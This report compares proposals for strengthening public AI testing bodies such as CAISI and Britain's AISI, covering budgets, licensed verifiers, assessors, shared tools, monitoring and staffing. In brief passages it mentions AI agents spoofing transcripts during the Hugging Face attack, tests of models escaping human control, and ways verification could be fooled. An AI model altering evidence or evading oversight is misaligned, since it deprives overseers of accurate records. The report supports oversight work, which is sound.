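By December 2026, politicians, researchers and companies had proposed five main ways to keep public institutes useful. Governments could enlarge their own testing bodies, license private testers, use research centers they already fund, concentrate on shared tools, or continuously measure AI progress. An institute could do several of these at once, and one American draft bill combines most of them. However, all five require the same scarce specialists.

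### A larger public tester with a legal basis

CAISI exists by decision of the commerce secretary rather than by law, so a later secretary could close it without asking Congress. Two proposals from June 2026 would establish it in law and increase its funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would double the center's regular budget. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposes ten times the present budget. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft, which members circulate before they introduce a bill.

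| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money for CAISI | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
| Total | $120 million | $300 million |
| CAISI's own access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Staff exempt from normal pay limits | Up to 15 | No fixed number |
| Expires after | 5 years | 3 years |

These sums are ceilings, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The smaller bill has made more progress. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, and its chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support more than $20 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the committee stopped at $20 million because a House procedural rule bars a bill from authorising more than a limit set by the Appropriations Committee.

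Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, and the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, has agreed that it would benefit from more resources (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). OpenAI has also asked for more support for the center, though a developer may like having a federal tester that has no power over it. With $100 million, CAISI would have slightly more than AISI's £66 million. Long hacking tests on 16 models would cost about $6.5 million, which is a third of a budget of about $20 million but less than a fifteenth of $100 million.

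Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". Transformer's main objection, that nobody in government has to listen to the center however many tests it runs, also applies to the larger sum.

Both texts address this by requiring the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy and by letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Such provisions might have brought CAISI into officials' first discussions of Mythos. A few presidential aides could still settle the matter by telephone, but they would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had told them the test results.

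The smaller bill is weaker on publication because under it the director "may" publish an evaluation but doesn't have to. Officials could therefore tell CAISI to pause its reports, as they did in June 2026. Congress could instead require publication, except for dangerous details.

In Britain the argument is more about legal powers than money. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposed compulsory testing before release and a new regulator to enforce it. AISI can warn a developer about a danger but cannot force the developer to act. Ritchie also suspects that voluntary access will fail when it matters most, because a developer that ignores a danger AISI has identified could face a negligence claim. As models become more dangerous, developers therefore have more reason not to ask AISI to test them.

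Companies might tell AISI less if a regulator could use the information against them. To address this risk, Ritchie would keep AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. AISI already keeps companies' secrets from Britain's competition and communications regulators. The American texts are meant to provide similar protection by forbidding any government to regulate a company using information the company gave CAISI voluntarily.

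### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also have CAISI license private testers, which it calls independent verification organisations. The main steps are these:

1. A would-be verifier shows that it is independent of the AI industry, discloses its funding, and submits the benchmarks and methods it plans to use.
2. Each developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue hires a licensed verifier to audit it every six months.
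3. The developer gives the verifier unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The verifier must report any important limits on what it could see.
4. The verifier judges whether the developer has done enough to prevent a catastrophe, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to property.
5. CAISI receives the verifier's report, and within 30 days the developer tells CAISI what it will do about the recommendations.

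A developer that refused access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A licensed verifier could insist on access, which METR has to negotiate with each laboratory. Verifiers could also pay market salaries and try different methods. CAISI could cover its costs by charging verifiers and developers fees, which would make it less dependent on Congress.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. Only "very large" developers would need a verifier. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for licensed verifiers, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

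The weakness of this proposal is that the developer chooses its own verifier. Suppose there are three honest verifiers, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a developer with poor safeguards. If CAISI assigned one at random, the developer would have a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer could consult all three and hire the most favourable, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Strict verifiers would also lose business, which would give them a reason to become less strict over time.

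The draft's standard easily allows this. It counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a lenient verifier could justify approval by expecting larger benefits, without hiding any danger.

Some clauses would limit the problem. CAISI would have to approve each verifier's methods and revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or whose approved models turned out to be unsafe. It could also order a repeat audit, but the draft does not require a different verifier to do it, and revoking a licence after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. The draft also gives verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations would take the job without this immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it removes a reason to be careful.

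A better remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this approach on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass than auditors hired by the factories. Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, but the incentives are much the same. CAISI could collect fees from developers, pay the verifiers itself and assign them at random.

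Drawing on auditing, Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also argues that checking under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late because the Act does not provide for records made as events happen. This objection is strong where AI agents can alter the evidence. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were spoofed, and a verifier who arrives months later might have only those transcripts to read.

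Licensing private verifiers does not remove the need for a strong public tester, because CAISI could end up merely relaying the verifiers' findings. Its own access to models would remain voluntary, while verifiers would have a legal right to access. CAISI could demand a verifier's full report and the supporting material, but without its own testers it would struggle to notice what the verifier had missed. The reports would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the public would get only periodic summaries.

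Time may be the largest obstacle. The first audits would be due a year after the draft became law, and the system would expire two years later. The draft may not become law at all. Transformer reported that its preemption clause, which would override state laws on developing AI models, had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats found the clause too broad. Some Republicans objected too, including Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees in July, would also override some state laws.

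### Federally funded research centers as assessors

Universities or nonprofits run federally funded research and development centers, which work for US agencies under long-term agreements. AI developers do not hire them. In an October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Iris Liu calls for the Defense Department to appoint some of these centers as independent assessors in the classified testing system that Trump created in June. In that system, the NSA applies a threshold it helped to set.

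Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services, in which an independent assessor examines a product before an agency authorises it.

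An extra assessor would take time and money. Liu replies that the cost is manageable because the centers already have contracts with the Defense Department, secure buildings and technical staff. That is fairly convincing about money, but time is more limited. The government has at most 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, and the assessor would have to share that time with the government.

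The centers would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but their ties to the Defense Department matter more here. The department sponsors several of them and includes the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that it had set the threshold badly. Congress could reduce this risk by having another department choose the assessor, or by requiring assessors to send the intelligence committees a copy of each disagreement.

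Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", such as a bank or power company that gets a model early. This would cost little and reveal nothing secret about the tests. Companies that the government turned down could see which standard they had failed to meet, and NIST, which has little say in the June system, would have something definite to produce.

### Shared tools, standards and research

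In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI should deepen its work on things that no foreign government can withhold. They want it to support Britain's assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers.

AISI's free testing software, Inspect, could become the standard tool, so a new testing firm would not have to build its own and could hire people who already knew it. AISI would also help set the requirements for testing AI in places such as power stations. The UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits testing bodies in other fields, would certify the firms that met them, giving buyers a list of suppliers.

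The British government estimates that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion now. Forecasts like this are very uncertain, but the proposal doesn't depend on them, because hospitals and banks need someone to test the AI they buy either way.

Dean Ball made a similar case for the American institute in early 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. Ball imagines a hospital technology chief who wants an AI system to update patient records. The regulator's guidance amounts to "do a good job and write a report about it", but neither the regulator nor the technology chief knows how to measure a good job. Ball wanted the institute, which would need no regulatory powers, to publish basic tools for building realistic tests, write guidelines for test developers, and perhaps pay for tests in particular industries.

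Another possible product is technology for proving claims about how a company uses its computers. If several countries agreed to limit the training of new models, an inspector would need to tell whether a data centre was running a finished model for customers or secretly training a new one. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, published in August 2026, Tom Milton (writing as tomsmilton), whose Sheffield company works on this problem, estimated that only about 15 engineers in the world worked on it full time. Milton wants AISI to begin by reviewing existing pilot projects and giving feedback. More ambitiously, it could try to fool them, for instance by disguising training as ordinary use. Milton estimates that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton's company could benefit, as Milton acknowledges in the article, but the field is small enough for the claim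 to be plausible.

A serious objection is that AISI's expertise comes partly from testing unreleased models. Its staff learned from GPT-6 Astra that their hardest cyber range was too easy, and an institute that saw such models only after launch would learn this later. It could also lose staff who joined to work at the frontier. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri ask AISI only to depend less on unreleased models, not to stop testing them. Tools and standards would stay useful during another interruption, and AISI could still run many of the tests on a model the day it went on sale.

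The greater danger may be that AISI takes on too much, since engineers who help testing firms with Inspect are unavailable to build the next cyber range. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and oppose making the institute a research funder, while Milton wants it to give grants and start a new team. AISI has partly made this choice, as it already gives grants to outside researchers.

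### Continuous monitoring of AI progress

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a broader proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), two years before the first institutes existed. They argued that governments learned about changes in AI too late to keep up, and should continuously measure its abilities and effects, much as they measure the economy. Governments would then know earlier when something dangerous was becoming possible, and could see where AI was doing some good.

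Public bodies have since taken up parts of this idea. AISI, for example, has published a trends report and estimated how far open-weight models lag behind. Both American texts would require CAISI to monitor trends. The draft Great American AI Act would also require a yearly report to Congress on dangerous abilities that models have or could plausibly gain in the next few years. The smaller bill would require CAISI to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the models it covers, whereas the NSA's threshold is secret.

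Monitoring is probably the cheapest of the five proposals per useful result. Running AISI's narrow hacking tasks on 16 models a year, at the larger token budget, would cost about $330,000 in tokens. Staff to write the tasks and read the results would cost much more, as would longer tasks. But a series of comparable results becomes more valuable every year, and an institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test models that are on sale.

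Monitoring only released models can miss the fastest changes. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose when METR included recent internal models. Agents inside a laboratory can also cause harm before anyone outside has used the model, as Hugging Face's experience showed.

The draft act would partly fix this. Developers would have to tell CAISI about a serious safety incident within 15 days, even if it involved a model they used only internally, and CAISI would give Congress an anonymised summary each year. The act would also set up a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from using their models internally. CAISI would then have information that no public test can provide, though it would still have to trust developers to notice and report incidents.

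The three-year expiry is especially harmful to monitoring. The National Hurricane Center can show how much its forecasts have improved because its published records of forecast error go back decades. A law that expired in 2029 or 2030 would leave CAISI with two or three annual reports, barely enough to show a trend.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require much of this. In June 2026 he called for compulsory tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, escape human control and automate AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally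 (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

The evaluators would have "employee-like access", meaning they would work in the laboratory and see roughly what its staff see. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for a law, and says it has begun. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem that nobody had written down. Salaries would cost little, judging by METR's small team at Anthropic. The greater drawback is the company's loss of secrecy, which Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's report.

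David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can use rules this way because they can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups cannot. Sacks had already complained in October that an "Anthropic-written" bill circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill applied to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a fixed threshold that catches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

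Sacks thinks developers who want to slow down should do so without asking the government for anything. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, instead of an approval system. The threat of a lawsuit is a good incentive when harms are small and easy to trace, but a poor one for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Courts would also need evidence of what the developer knew, and independent tests are one of the best sources of that evidence.

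Suspicion of Amodei extends beyond Trump's allies. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, argued that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

Some details support this worry. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have governments "and industry" set the standards for independent evaluators, so companies would help decide who was qualified to judge them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require CAISI to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, and names no one else outside government to consult at that stage. Developers know a great deal that CAISI needs, but CAISI should also have to consult academics and the buyers of AI systems.

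The charge is weaker against the core of Amodei's plan. Obernolte and Trahan's draft shows that a law can exempt start-ups by setting a revenue threshold as well as a computing threshold. Evaluators inside Anthropic could also embarrass the company, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's public risk report. Capture is a real danger if a laboratory chooses its evaluators and can end their visits, but a much smaller one if they are public employees whom it cannot send away, like bank examiners. Public employees can still become too friendly with the company, so an institute would have to rotate them.

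### Who should write which tests

No institute can write every test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to produce one: a government writes it, works with a contractor, gives a grant to an outside group, or leaves it to the AI company. The paper gives nine criteria for choosing among them, used to determine first who is capable of writing the test and then who is suitable. A company may know its model best but still be a bad choice because it has a conflict of interest.

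The existing institutes' experience suggests a fairly clear division of labor. Governments should write the tests that need secret information, such as those for weapons, and those that developers must not see in advance. CAISI's unpublished PortBench, for example, exposed a weakness that DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had hidden. Companies should run the routine tests during training, because only they have the model then and they need answers within hours. Universities, nonprofits and industry bodies are better placed to write tests for particular jobs. Ball gives the example of the Coalition for Health AI.

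A reader of Ball's article suggested that existing regulators pay for the tests in their own industries so the institute could focus its own work. This seems right for hospitals, where a health regulator knows what a dangerous mistake looks like. The institute would still need to check that the tests measured what they were supposed to, since most regulators have few people who can do this.

### Hiring and keeping the testers

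All of these plans need people whom AI companies also want to hire. Both American texts would let the commerce secretary pay experts up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000, which is about 50% more than AISI's limit. The smaller bill caps these appointments at 15. The draft act sets no cap and would also remove the cap of 15 on a similar power that NIST already has. AI companies can still offer several times as much, so higher pay would mainly help recruit people who would like to work for the government but cannot afford such a large pay cut.

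Secure jobs and interesting work may matter as much as salary. Transformer suggests that establishing CAISI in law would help it recruit, which is plausible given how often its name and director have changed. Better computing would also help, because researchers want to run large experiments. The draft act includes shared testbeds and a national AI research resource, and AISI already has priority access to public supercomputers.

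Secondments, in which an employee works elsewhere for a fixed time, are quicker to arrange than new jobs. The smaller bill would let CAISI exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries, so a cyber specialist from AISI could spend six months in Washington and take home what CAISI had learned. It also includes a request for recommendations on borrowing people from outside government, which could include staff from the AI companies. Those staff know the most about frontier models, but they would be testing the products of their past and future employers or of a direct rival. Neither text's staffing clauses set a waiting period before a tester can join a developer. A one-year ban on testing a former employer's models would be an easy first step, though in such a small field it would leave some tests short of people.
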